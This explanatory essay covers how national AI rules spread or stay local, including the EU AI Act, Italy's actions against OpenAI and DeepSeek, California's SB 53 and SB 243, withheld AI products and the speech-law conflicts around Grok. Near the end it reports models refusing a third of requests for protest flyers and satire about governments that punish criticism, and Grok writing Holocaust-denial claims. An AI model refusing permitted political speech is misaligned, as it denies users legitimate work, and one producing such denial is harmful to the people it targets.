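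A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is one that can perform many kinds of task. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

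Most of these duties resemble the first rule in the invented example, since they concern how the developer built and tested the model. According to the Act's preamble, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. A developer that trains in Texas can therefore avoid the duty only by not selling in Europe. This meets Bradford's condition that the target of the regulation can't move away.

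In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the first list of signatories, published that August. The Act applies to all of them if they offer models in the EU, whether or not they signed.

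### Paperwork or behavior?

These duties affect people outside Europe in a limited way. Anyone can read a public summary of training data, and a company that assesses a model's risks for the EU is usually examining the same parameters that serve users in Brazil. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) describes the Act as reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo, but a company can change its internal rules without changing how its model answers questions.

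It is hard to find a worldwide change in a model's behavior that a developer attributes to the Act. Some safety practices match the code of practice, but Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks for managing severe risks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024, before the code existed. The code can't have been the reason for creating these frameworks, though it may have made them more detailed or harder to abandon.

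Grok's case has a similar timing problem. X limited photo editing worldwide more than ten months before the EU's ban on undressing tools took effect. The ban didn't cause the limit, though it might keep X from reversing it. Pressure under existing European law may have contributed, along with blocks and investigations elsewhere.

For a convincing test, researchers would ask a model the same questions from Paris and São Paulo before and after a European rule took effect. If the answers changed in both cities, the rule might have spread, but the developer could also have released a new model that week for other reasons. Researchers would need the company's explanation, or several rules with different starting dates, to tell these causes apart.

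The evidence on other governments copying the Act is mixed. They have borrowed its categories but have been much less willing to borrow its penalties. Like the Act, South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for systems with a high impact on people and requires labels on AI-generated content, but its fines are far smaller. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and contains no fines. A Canadian bill that resembled the European approach lapsed in January 2025, and Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

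### What OpenAI changed for Italy in 2023

Italy is a closer test because its regulators asked chatbot companies for specific changes, and the records mostly show who received each one.

On March 30, 2023, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then listed nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete before the service could return. Several measures had to be available "at least" to people connecting from Italy, so OpenAI could decide whether to offer them more widely. ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28.

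| Who received it | Change |
|---|---|
| Italy | A "welcome back" page with a link to the privacy policy; a button to confirm that the user was 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent |
| Europe | A form for objecting to the use of personal data in training |
| Everyone | A public explanation of how OpenAI uses personal data in training; a switch that turns off chat history and keeps new conversations out of training |

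The age check is the clearest example of a rule that stayed local. The Fix describes how anyone who opened ChatGPT from Italy had to click a green button or log out. The Garante required this only for people connecting from Italy, and a similar page elsewhere would have added a step for millions of users with no legal benefit. The Garante also demanded an information campaign, but only in the Italian media.

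OpenAI offered the objection form to users throughout the EU, as Chan reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (2023). People without an account could use it too, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023). OpenAI did more than the Garante required, but this is weak evidence for the Brussels effect because the GDPR gives people in France and Spain the same right to object, and their regulators could soon have made the same demand.

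Two of the changes applied to everyone. One was the new explanation, which Blitz Quotidiano reported was for users and non-users in Europe and the rest of the world. A web page costs the same however many people read it, so OpenAI had little reason to withhold the explanation from Americans.

Lewis Silkin and Privacy Laws & Business describe the switch that keeps conversations out of training as a measure for European users, but OpenAI announced that same week that the switch was reaching all users. OpenAI's account is more reliable on this point because the company was describing its own product. The switch counts against the idea that interface changes stay local, since OpenAI offered it everywhere even though it could have limited it to Europe and kept more training data from users elsewhere.

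Reputation is a plausible explanation, since users in other countries would have noticed that only Europeans could protect their conversations. OpenAI may also have wanted the switch for its own reasons. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't mention Italy, described the switch as easier than an existing way to opt out, and promised a new subscription for professionals who needed more control over their data. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Garante influenced the decision or at least hastened it.

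Only one of the nine measures came close to changing ChatGPT's answers. The Garante wanted people to be able to correct false personal information in the model's output or, where that was technically impossible, to have their data erased. According to Lewis Silkin, OpenAI warned in its privacy notice that its models' complexity might prevent corrections and told people to request deletion instead. Users in Italy thus gained new rights over their data but probably returned to the same model everyone else was using.

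### What DeepSeek agreed to

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law. In April 2025 it opened a case against DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough about hallucinations, which are false or invented statements in a model's answers. DeepSeek's only warning described the answers as "for reference only" and was in English even when the user wrote in Italian.

The AGCM made DeepSeek's proposals binding and closed the case on December 16, 2025, without finding that the company had broken the law. The proposals, set out in DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), have no end date and use a different test of who is covered for each part of the service.

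| Commitment | What triggers it | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use in Italian | An Italian network address | People who appear to be in Italy |
| A permanent warning below the chat box, and another on medical, legal and financial answers | A question in Italian | Italian speakers in any country |
| Fewer hallucinations | No trigger stated | Probably everyone who uses the model |

DeepSeek states that the permanent warning will appear in Italian regardless of the user's network address. An Italian speaker in Switzerland should therefore see it, while a German tourist in Rome who writes in German should not. The tourist would still see the terms of use in Italian, which she may not understand. Language is an easy signal to use for a warning that people have to understand, but it means the commitment covers some users outside Italy and misses some inside it.

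DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations, partly by changing how it trains the model. It said it would remove poor data before training, train the model on questions and answers chosen to correct the problem, and use a reward model, which scores answers during training, to penalize invented statements. It would also give the model access to live web searches and favor authoritative sources. DeepSeek described none of the training measures as specific to Italy, and it would have to build a separate Italian model to confine them there. The AGCM (2025) decision likewise refers to reducing the average number of hallucinations in the company's models, with no territorial limit.

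So the agreement applies partly beyond Italy, and the split is roughly what the inequality predicts. According to the AGCM, the Italian terms of use were the first time DeepSeek had customized its site for a single country. The customization was to a document, and a second version of a document takes little work to produce.

DeepSeek's commitment to work on the model itself probably reached users everywhere, but two things weaken it as evidence that a national rule became the worldwide default. First, DeepSeek may have promised little that it wasn't going to do anyway, since fewer false answers make a better product in every country. It told the AGCM that it was already improving its data and using several sources to reduce hallucinations, and it said in its proposals that it had already done some of the new training. Second, the AGCM considered the warnings and translated terms sufficient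 by themselves and treated the work on the model as a welcome extra, so Italian law didn't require that work.

The public record doesn't show how much the model improved either. DeepSeek had 90 days to report on its compliance. In April 2026, AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) announced that the French developer Mistral, the chatbot service Nova AI and DeepSeek had added permanent warnings in Italian. Only DeepSeek had also agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations, and the announcement didn't include any measurement of the result.

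DeepSeek's cooperation is also a little surprising. It has no office outside China, offers its chatbot free, and had already removed its app from Italian app stores in January 2025, though the website remained available. With so little revenue at stake, it might have left Italy if the demand had been expensive to meet, but translating a document and adding a sentence below a chat box cost almost nothing. The lawyers' network GALA notes that the decision doesn't bind other developers, but they can learn from it what the AGCM considers an effective warning.

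### Does California have the same influence?

Bradford built her theory on an older idea, the "California effect". California has a large market and often sets strict consumer and environmental rules, so companies that sell there sometimes adopt its standards for the whole United States. Two California AI laws that took effect on January 1, 2026 differ in much the same way as the two rules in the invented example.

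The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

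A developer can't sensibly assess a model's catastrophic risks for California alone, because the same parameters serve users in other states and countries. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework for complying with California's SB 53, and anyone in the world can read it. But SB 53 doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so its immediate result is again paperwork. It could affect model behavior indirectly, because a large developer that drops safeguards it promised in its framework may be fined, and those safeguards usually protect users everywhere.

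California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, regulates what users see. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. An operator could apply most of these measures only to users in California.

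Some parts of California's SB 243 might spread anyway. Few companies would want to explain why their chatbot refers suicidal teenagers in Los Angeles to a crisis line but doesn't do the same for those in Phoenix. A break reminder every three hours reduces use of the product, so a company has more reason to keep that local. The evidence so far can't confirm this, because OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025 and announced in September that it would estimate users' ages, both before the governor signed SB 243 in October. Also in August, parents sued the company over their son's suicide, and lawsuits can change a product nationwide without any new statute.

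California has had a clearer influence on other legislatures. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. This is the de jure effect between states. Having similar laws in both states also gives developers less reason to treat California separately.

Federal officials have tried to stop states from setting such rules. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state laws that place undue burdens on AI, while leaving room for states to protect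 children.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, which only Congress can override and only a court can strike down. If Congress followed the White House's recommendations, SB 53 would be at greater risk than the parts of SB 243 that protect minors. The effect on developers might still be modest, because the EU requires similar risk assessments from anyone who sells a powerful model there. A company that stopped publishing a framework for California would still have to do much of the work for the EU.

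### Is Europe's influence weakening?

The delay to the high-risk rules is part of a larger retreat. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the European Commission's "Digital Omnibus", proposed in November 2025, also covers the GDPR, cookie rules and the Data Act. The Commission presents it as a way to cut companies' costs. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry finds the changes too slow, while digital-rights groups think they go too far.

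Critics of the retreat are describing the loss of Bradford's third condition, a preference for strict rules. Market size can't make up for that loss, because a company that already meets a weak rule at home has nothing to change. Repeated delays may also reduce the EU's influence abroad before any rule gets weaker. A developer that expects the EU to revise a requirement has good reason to wait or build a temporary version for Europe instead of redesigning its product for the world.

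One reply is that the EU has changed less than the criticism suggests. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo says that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and regrets that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU mainly gave itself more time. If she is right, the strict rules will still take effect, and companies that ignore them are taking a risk.

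The EU has also tightened some rules. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the package that delayed some duties also added restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated sexual images of children. The dates for the general-purpose model duties did not change. These duties are the most likely to spread to other countries, because developers are reluctant to build a second version of a general-purpose model.

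A different criticism is that AI products are so easy to split by jurisdiction that even strict European rules would change them only in Europe. The Italian age check and the features that companies don't offer in the EU support this. The switch for chat history is a counterexample, but reputation seems to have been the main reason it spread, and reputation matters only when users elsewhere want the same protection. It would do little to spread a European restriction that Americans regard as censorship.

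Bradford expected in 2014 that the main limit on the EU's power would come from within the EU, since foreign governments could do little to constrain it. The retreat fits the prediction about internal limits, but the claim about foreign governments now looks less certain. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. Such tariffs would impose costs on the EU for keeping the AI Act strict, including on carmakers and other exporters that have nothing to do with AI, without changing what developers pay to comply.

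## What happens when a developer stays out of a country?

A company will leave a market when following the rules there costs more than the market is worth. Cost is one of four main reasons for staying away, and what would bring a company back depends on the reason.

- Principle: the company could afford to comply but refuses to do what the law demands. It should return only if the law changes.
- Cost or legal uncertainty: the company doesn't know what the law requires, or finds it too expensive. It should return once it has a clear answer or a cheap way to comply.
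- National security: the company, or its own government, fears what some users would do with the product. The excluded country could repeal all its AI rules and nothing would change.
- Bargaining: the company wants a regulator to accept its terms, and uses the missing product as pressure.

The reason a company gives for staying out of a country is weak evidence of its motive. A company that wants a concession has reason to exaggerate how hard a rule is to follow, and one that only finds the rule expensive may call it dangerous. Some companies give no reason. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* reports that Google confirmed the feature was unavailable there but didn't explain why. Two privacy settlements are the most likely cause.

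### Google's Chinese search engine, 2006–2010

Google's experience in China is the best-documented precedent. Until 2006 the company served Chinese users from abroad and filtered nothing. Google later told Congress that it refused to compromise after China blocked the site in 2002, and that access largely returned within about two weeks. But government censorship then stopped many politically sensitive searches from reaching Google's servers, and some users ended up at Chinese search engines instead. The site was also slow, and McLaughlin (2006), in *Google in China*, admitted that it seemed to be down about 10% of the time. Google Images worked about half the time, and Google News never did.

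In January 2006 Google launched Google.cn, which filtered its own results. Google (2010) later recalled believing that better access to information would outweigh its discomfort at censoring some of it. Radio Free Asia's *Google Follows Chinese Rules* (2006) reported that a search for "June 4", the date of the Tiananmen killings, brought up foreign news coverage on the American site but no mention of the event on the Chinese one.

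Google told Google.cn users that it had removed some results because of local law. This early omission notice was less detailed than the one OpenAI now promises, because it didn't specify what kind of content was missing. The internet researcher Rebecca MacKinnon, quoted in Global Voices' *Google.cn in China* (2006), wanted Google to publish its list of blocked words and addresses and name the laws behind it. She also thought Google should consider closing the Chinese site if China ever blocked Google.com completely.

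Google's notice may have influenced competitors. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* found that Microsoft's Chinese search engine, then in testing, told users about censorship only in some cases. Yahoo's Chinese site added a notice in late July 2006, perhaps in response to criticism. Index on Censorship later credited Google's openness with directly changing how other search engines operated in China, but the timing fits general public pressure equally well.

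Google also offered no email or blogs on its Chinese service, so that the police couldn't press it for users' data. According to Human Rights Watch, Yahoo had handed over information on four government critics, and Chinese courts convicted them.

On January 12, 2010, Google announced that it would stop filtering its search results in China. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) says that attackers in China had targeted Google and more than twenty other US companies, and that intruders had been getting into the Gmail accounts of dozens of people who campaigned for human rights in China. It also cites new attempts to limit speech online. Google had accepted censorship for four years, so principle alone doesn't explain the timing. The attack and the surveillance seem to have changed how Google saw the system it was taking part in.

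From March, Google sent mainland users to its unfiltered Hong Kong site, but China's national firewall still blocked searches for banned terms. Chinese officials threatened not to renew Google's license, and in June Google replaced the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site, as Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010) reported. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from more than a third to about a fifth within a year, mostly to Baidu's benefit. Since 2014, China has blocked nearly all of Google's services. Google later worked on Dragonfly, a new censored search engine for China, but dropped it after employees protested.

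### Withheld AI products

The table gives the main AI cases and the latest position known for each.

| Product and place | Stated reason | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on EU iPhones and iPads, from June 2024 | EU competition law | Reversed in spring 2025 for most features |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models in the EU, from July 2024 | Unpredictable regulation | Exclusion still in the Llama 4 license of April 2025 |
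| Ash, a therapy chatbot, in Illinois, from August 2025 | State law on AI therapy | Law still in force in August 2026 |
| Claude for Chinese-controlled companies anywhere, from September 2025 | National security | No end date |
| Siri AI on EU iPhones and iPads, announced June 2026 | EU competition law | No release date given |
| Claude Fable 5 for everyone, from June 12, 2026 | US export controls | Reversed on July 1, 2026 |
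| GPT-5.6 for most customers, from June 26, 2026 | US government request | Reversed on July 9, 2026 |

Meta's exclusion covers models that handle images as well as text. When Meta announced the policy, it was in dispute with European regulators over training on people's public posts, so the uncertainty it complained about was partly real. The license bars people and companies based in the EU from using the models directly, but lets them use products that others build with them. A start-up in Lyon can't use the model, but its customers can buy much the same service from an American competitor. Because the models are open-weight, the license mostly deters companies large enough to worry about a lawsuit.

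Apple's dispute is about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires large platforms to open their systems to competitors. Mitchell (2026), in *Siri AI Delayed Indefinitely in the EU for iOS 27*, notes that some features from the earlier delay arrived months late and others never came. Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that regulators accepted none of its proposals this time. According to The News International's *Apple Blocks Siri AI on EU iPhones, Here's Why* (2026), Apple objects that rival assistants would get the same access as Siri AI to read messages, make purchases and control apps, and that attackers could exploit this to reach private data.

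Apple planned to release Siri AI in the EU on Macs, which aren't subject to the DMA's duties for iPhones. That supports its claim that the obstacle is the DMA rather than European privacy or AI law. It doesn't show that the security risk is as serious as Apple claims, or that Apple's proposals were adequate. Apple also publicized the regulators' refusals on the day it introduced the product, which looks like bargaining. It accepted a local partner and government registration in China, but it resists the European rule, which would help its competitors.

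### Therapy chatbots in Illinois

Illinois' law, enacted on August 1, 2025, bans AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though therapists may still use it for notes and planning. Legislators passed the law almost unanimously, according to *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* (Silverboard and Santana, 2025). Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reported that violations can bring a $10,000 fine and that meditation apps such as Calm are exempt.

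Ash had launched publicly the month before as "the first AI designed for therapy". It stopped people in Illinois from creating profiles and told them it had decided not to operate there while the state worked out its policy. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) describes how Ash later urged Illinois users to email their legislators about "misguided legislation" that banned specialized apps but not general chatbots.

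Earkick, a competing app, stayed, though its chief executive called the law "very muddy". Around the same time, the company changed its description of its chatbot from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". Changing a label is much cheaper than leaving a state, but it may not work. Frederic Reamer, a professor emeritus of social work who has testified as an expert in such cases, told ClearHealthCosts (2026) that a state like Illinois would look at what an app does, whatever the company calls it.

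### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and some other countries. In September 2025, its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to companies controlled by owners in those countries, wherever the companies operate. That includes any company in which those owners hold more than 50%, directly or through other firms. A Singapore software business owned by a Beijing company therefore loses access, even if all its employees live in Singapore.

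Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that they would use Claude's outputs to train competing models. The statement presents national security and commercial self-interest as reasons for the same policy. Because the security argument is about companies under a government's control, it explains the ownership rule better than it explains why a schoolteacher in Chengdu can't use Claude.

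### What the US asked for in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. On June 2, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for the government to vet advanced models before release. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both.

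Nationality was central to the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as covering any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the order also stopped exports to every foreign destination, because officials feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. Under those terms, an American living in Ohio could have kept using Fable 5, but a Canadian living there could not.

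The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. The signals developers use to guess a user's country reveal almost nothing about that user's citizenship.

The order's legal basis was new. The Commerce Department had long held that using software over the internet is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

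On June 26 the government changed its test for access to Mythos 5 from nationality to membership of an approved organization. Its new letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted listed organizations and their foreign employees from the controls on that model. Fable 5 stayed off until the government lifted its controls on June 30. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day.

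OpenAI received a government request instead of an order. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), also dated June 26, OpenAI said it was limiting the new models to trusted partners at the government's request and had shared their participation with officials. The announcement did not mention country or nationality as a criterion. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer, and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, put the number of customers at roughly 20. OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent. It released the models broadly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

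Anthropic's response to the American order stayed in place after the order ended. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards, so Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks their method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests, and because Anthropic applied it worldwide, the American order still affects programmers in other countries.

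### Do people use the product anyway?

When a developer stays out of a country, some people and companies there still use its models. RTÉ reports that people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, and Anthropic wrote its ownership rule because Chinese companies were getting access through foreign subsidiaries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used OpenAI's withdrawal from Italy as a natural experiment, comparing Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around blocks rose. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) searched scientific preprints for words typical of early ChatGPT, such as "delve". They found more signs of ChatGPT in papers from countries where OpenAI didn't offer it than in those from other countries.

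Programmers and scientists are better than most people at evading a block, and scientists who write in a second language have more use for a chatbot that polishes English, so the findings probably don't extend to someone who wants help with a tax form. They suggest that withholding a model works worst against skilled users, which is a serious weakness when the motive is national security.

Other users switch to local products. When OpenAI began blocking developers in China in July 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered them discounts or free use if they switched. RTÉ credits the absence of American products with spurring the growth of Chinese models. That is plausible, but OpenAI's decision can explain only part of the growth, because China's registration rules would have protected local companies anyway.

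Substitutes also limit what a security ban can achieve. Anthropic tested the one working attack in Amazon's report and found that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also told reporters that other public models shared any risks he found. For that technique, then, the ban kept very little from foreign spies. A ban on Mythos 5 is easier to defend because Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other.

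### Does leaving change the law?

In most of these cases, staying out did not change the rules. China kept its censorship rules after Google left, and officials had told the company that self-censorship was not negotiable. The Illinois ban was still in force a year after Ash withdrew. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in 2025 without any amendment to the DMA. The United States did lift its controls on Fable 5, but only after Anthropic had changed its safeguards under government pressure.

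The clearest success was by a social media company, Facebook, which removed news from its Australian service in February 2021 to protest a bill that would make it pay publishers. The government amended the bill within about a week, and Facebook restored the news. Facebook had millions of Australian users, and parliament hadn't yet passed the bill. Ash, by contrast, was a month-old app, and almost every legislator had just voted for the law it faced. Siri AI is somewhere in between because it has many potential users but the law is already in force.

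### Complicity or worse choices

The moral case for leaving is that a company should not censor for a government or help it find its critics, and leaving stops both. Four people were convicted after Yahoo gave up their data, and no benefit to other users makes up for that.

The argument against leaving is that users still get censored information afterward. Before 2006, Google removed nothing from its results, but Chinese users still got censored results, with no notice from Google. After 2010, a mainland user who searched for a banned term could lose the connection. Google was no longer taking part in the censorship, but people in China were probably no better informed. Similarly, if a foreign chatbot left the country that requires the interior ministry's account of the Lantern Party, users there would be left with chatbots that give that account without a label.

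Much depends on whether the alternative is worse, which is uncertain in Illinois. The law leaves general chatbots available, and Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* argues that people will keep using them. The best evidence for specialized apps comes from Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot. In a randomized trial, people with depression who used it had 51% fewer symptoms on average, but staff monitored every conversation and stepped in when a reply was harmful. Ash's study had no control group, so it can't show that Illinois lost anything valuable. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot research, objects that the law gives developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the ban, thinks it is a "privileged position" to offer people in crisis a bot because therapists are scarce.

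A company can enter a country with only some of its products. Google ran a search engine in China without email, so it didn't hold the kind of data that Yahoo gave up. For four years, Chinese users had a faster service, and Google told them when results had been removed. An AI developer could similarly offer a chatbot that doesn't store conversations and withhold the features that need an account. The developer would still be censoring answers, but it would have much less data to hand over when the police asked.

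## Should a developer obey a local law that restricts its users' rights?

A developer that keeps offering any of its products in a country has to obey the law there or face the consequences. Most laws, such as tax and product-safety rules, raise no difficulty because obeying them takes nothing important from users. The difficulty comes from laws that stop people from learning or saying things they have a right to learn or say, such as the ban on describing the Lantern Party. The UN Global Compact's *Meeting the Responsibility to Respect in Situations of Conflicting Legal Requirements*, a guide for businesses, treats obeying the law as central to a company's responsibility to respect human rights, but acknowledges that some laws make this responsibility difficult or impossible to meet.

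### Reasons to obey

The main argument for obeying is that peoples have a right to govern themselves. Kolt and colleagues describe law as a society's best attempt to resolve its disagreements. Citizens of a democracy can lobby legislators, comment on draft regulations and serve on juries, but they have almost no say in a developer's specification. A San Francisco company that disobeys a Danish statute puts its own opinion above that of the people who have to live with the result.

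*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) argues from the right to development that nations are free to choose how they engage in AI governance, though it adds that this right is not unconditional. The argument matters most for countries without AI developers of their own.

Self-government is a weaker argument for obeying local law where nobody elected the government. But a foreign company doesn't gain authority because the ruler lacks it, since nobody in the country elected the company either. Companies also have their own interests. When governments moved against Grok's sexualized images, Elon Musk called the effort an "excuse for censorship", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A developer that ignored every law it considered unjust could have ignored the laws against those images too.

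Reasonable people also disagree about how far the law should protect religion from mockery or private citizens from exposure. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, observed in General Comment No. 34 that ideas about morals come from many traditions, and concluded that a state must not base limits on speech on only one. The Committee was addressing governments, but a company that serves most of the world has at least as much reason to avoid imposing a single tradition.

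If the developer breaks the law, other people may suffer for it. The police could arrest its local sales manager, for example. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is an alliance of technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups. *The GNI Principles* commits member companies to always seek to protect the safety and liberty of staff who may be at risk. A user could also get into trouble for having a banned text on her phone. That risk is a better reason to warn her than to refuse, since she probably knows the danger better than the developer does.

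Finally, a restricted model can still explain a diagnosis or teach chemistry. OpenAI says it operates legally so that everyone can have access. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The Operation of the GNI Principles*, some member companies say they can respect rights better in the long run by operating in difficult countries than by staying away. These companies also earn money by staying. GNI concedes that even principled conduct and joint advocacy may not improve a government's policies, but users can still get help from the model if those policies don't change.

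### Reasons to keep one standard

The opposing case rests on rights that people have even where their country's law denies them. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". The covenant binds states, not companies, and some states, including China, have not ratified it. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights do apply to companies. Under the commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, every business has the same responsibility to respect human rights wherever it operates. A user in the country that bans descriptions of the Lantern Party therefore has the same claim on the developer as a user elsewhere.

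A developer that hides facts for a government also takes part in the wrong. *The Global Network Initiative*, a book chapter on the alliance, warns that technology companies increasingly risk becoming complicit in censorship and in disclosing what users do online, especially where the rule of law is weak. The charge is more serious for a chatbot than for a search engine that removes a link from a list of other people's pages, because the chatbot writes a new account that looks complete despite the missing facts.

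One concession may invite more demands. A government that learns what a developer removed for another country can ask for the same removals, and Human Rights Watch titled its 2006 report on search engines in China *Race to the Bottom*. This escalation is plausible but hard to test. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts on X. In September, IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* reported an order against the whole account, which nobody had yet applied. Turkey's demands grew, but there is no evidence that X's response to the first order led to the second.

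Restrictions can also affect people who aren't subject to such laws. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies. Its researchers connected from Australia and asked in English for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places, including Thailand and Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, while the other five, including Japan and the UK, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests about the places that actively enforce such laws and 14% of requests about the others.

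The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* warns that models may be exporting repressive governments' speech norms to countries that protect free speech. The test supports this warning for Australian users, but it doesn't support an objection to complying with local law, because nothing suggests that any developer had agreed to obey Thai law and then let the restriction spread. The Board couldn't determine why the models refused. They might have learned the restrictions from their training data, or become cautious about protests in dangerous places.

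Users everywhere also need to know whether a developer has changed its model for a government, because secret changes for one government give people elsewhere less reason to trust the model's answers. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy against companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the Commission's concern speculative but sees a real problem in the censorship that the Oversight Board measured. A policy like the Commission's might give American developers a legal reason to disclose what they omit for foreign governments, but a government that dislikes accurate answers could also use a ban on distortion against them.

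### The three-part test for limits on speech

Human rights law doesn't treat every limit on speech as a violation. Under Article 19 of the covenant, a restriction must meet three conditions, which the Human Rights Committee explains in General Comment No. 34:

- It must be provided by law. People must be able to find the rule and understand what it forbids, and it must not give officials unlimited discretion.
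- It must serve a permitted purpose: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- It must be necessary and proportionate. The government has to show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and a specific threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that would work.

The Committee refuses to give governments a "margin of appreciation", the leeway that some courts allow national authorities in judging what their country needs. So the argument from reasonable disagreement is weaker here than in politics. A state can choose among purposes and methods, but it can't show that a restriction is necessary merely by asserting that its society is different.

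Grok has come into conflict with speech law in Turkey, where the authorities accused it of insulting President Erdogan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). A legal scholar quoted in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) put the number of posts at about 50.

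In France, Grok wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, a common claim among Holocaust deniers. *France investigates Elon Musk's Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* (Adamson, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the government was taking action. Prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation of X and raided the company in Paris in February 2026, according to WYSU (2026). Musk did not attend a voluntary interview with prosecutors in April, according to *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026).

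The table applies the three conditions to general versions of the two laws.

| Condition | Ban on Holocaust denial | Ban on criticizing the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Provided by law | Met if the statute names the crimes that people may not deny | Often not met, because "insult" and "disrespect" leave officials so much discretion |
| Permitted purpose | The rights of Jewish people to live without fear of antisemitism | The ruler's reputation, or public order |
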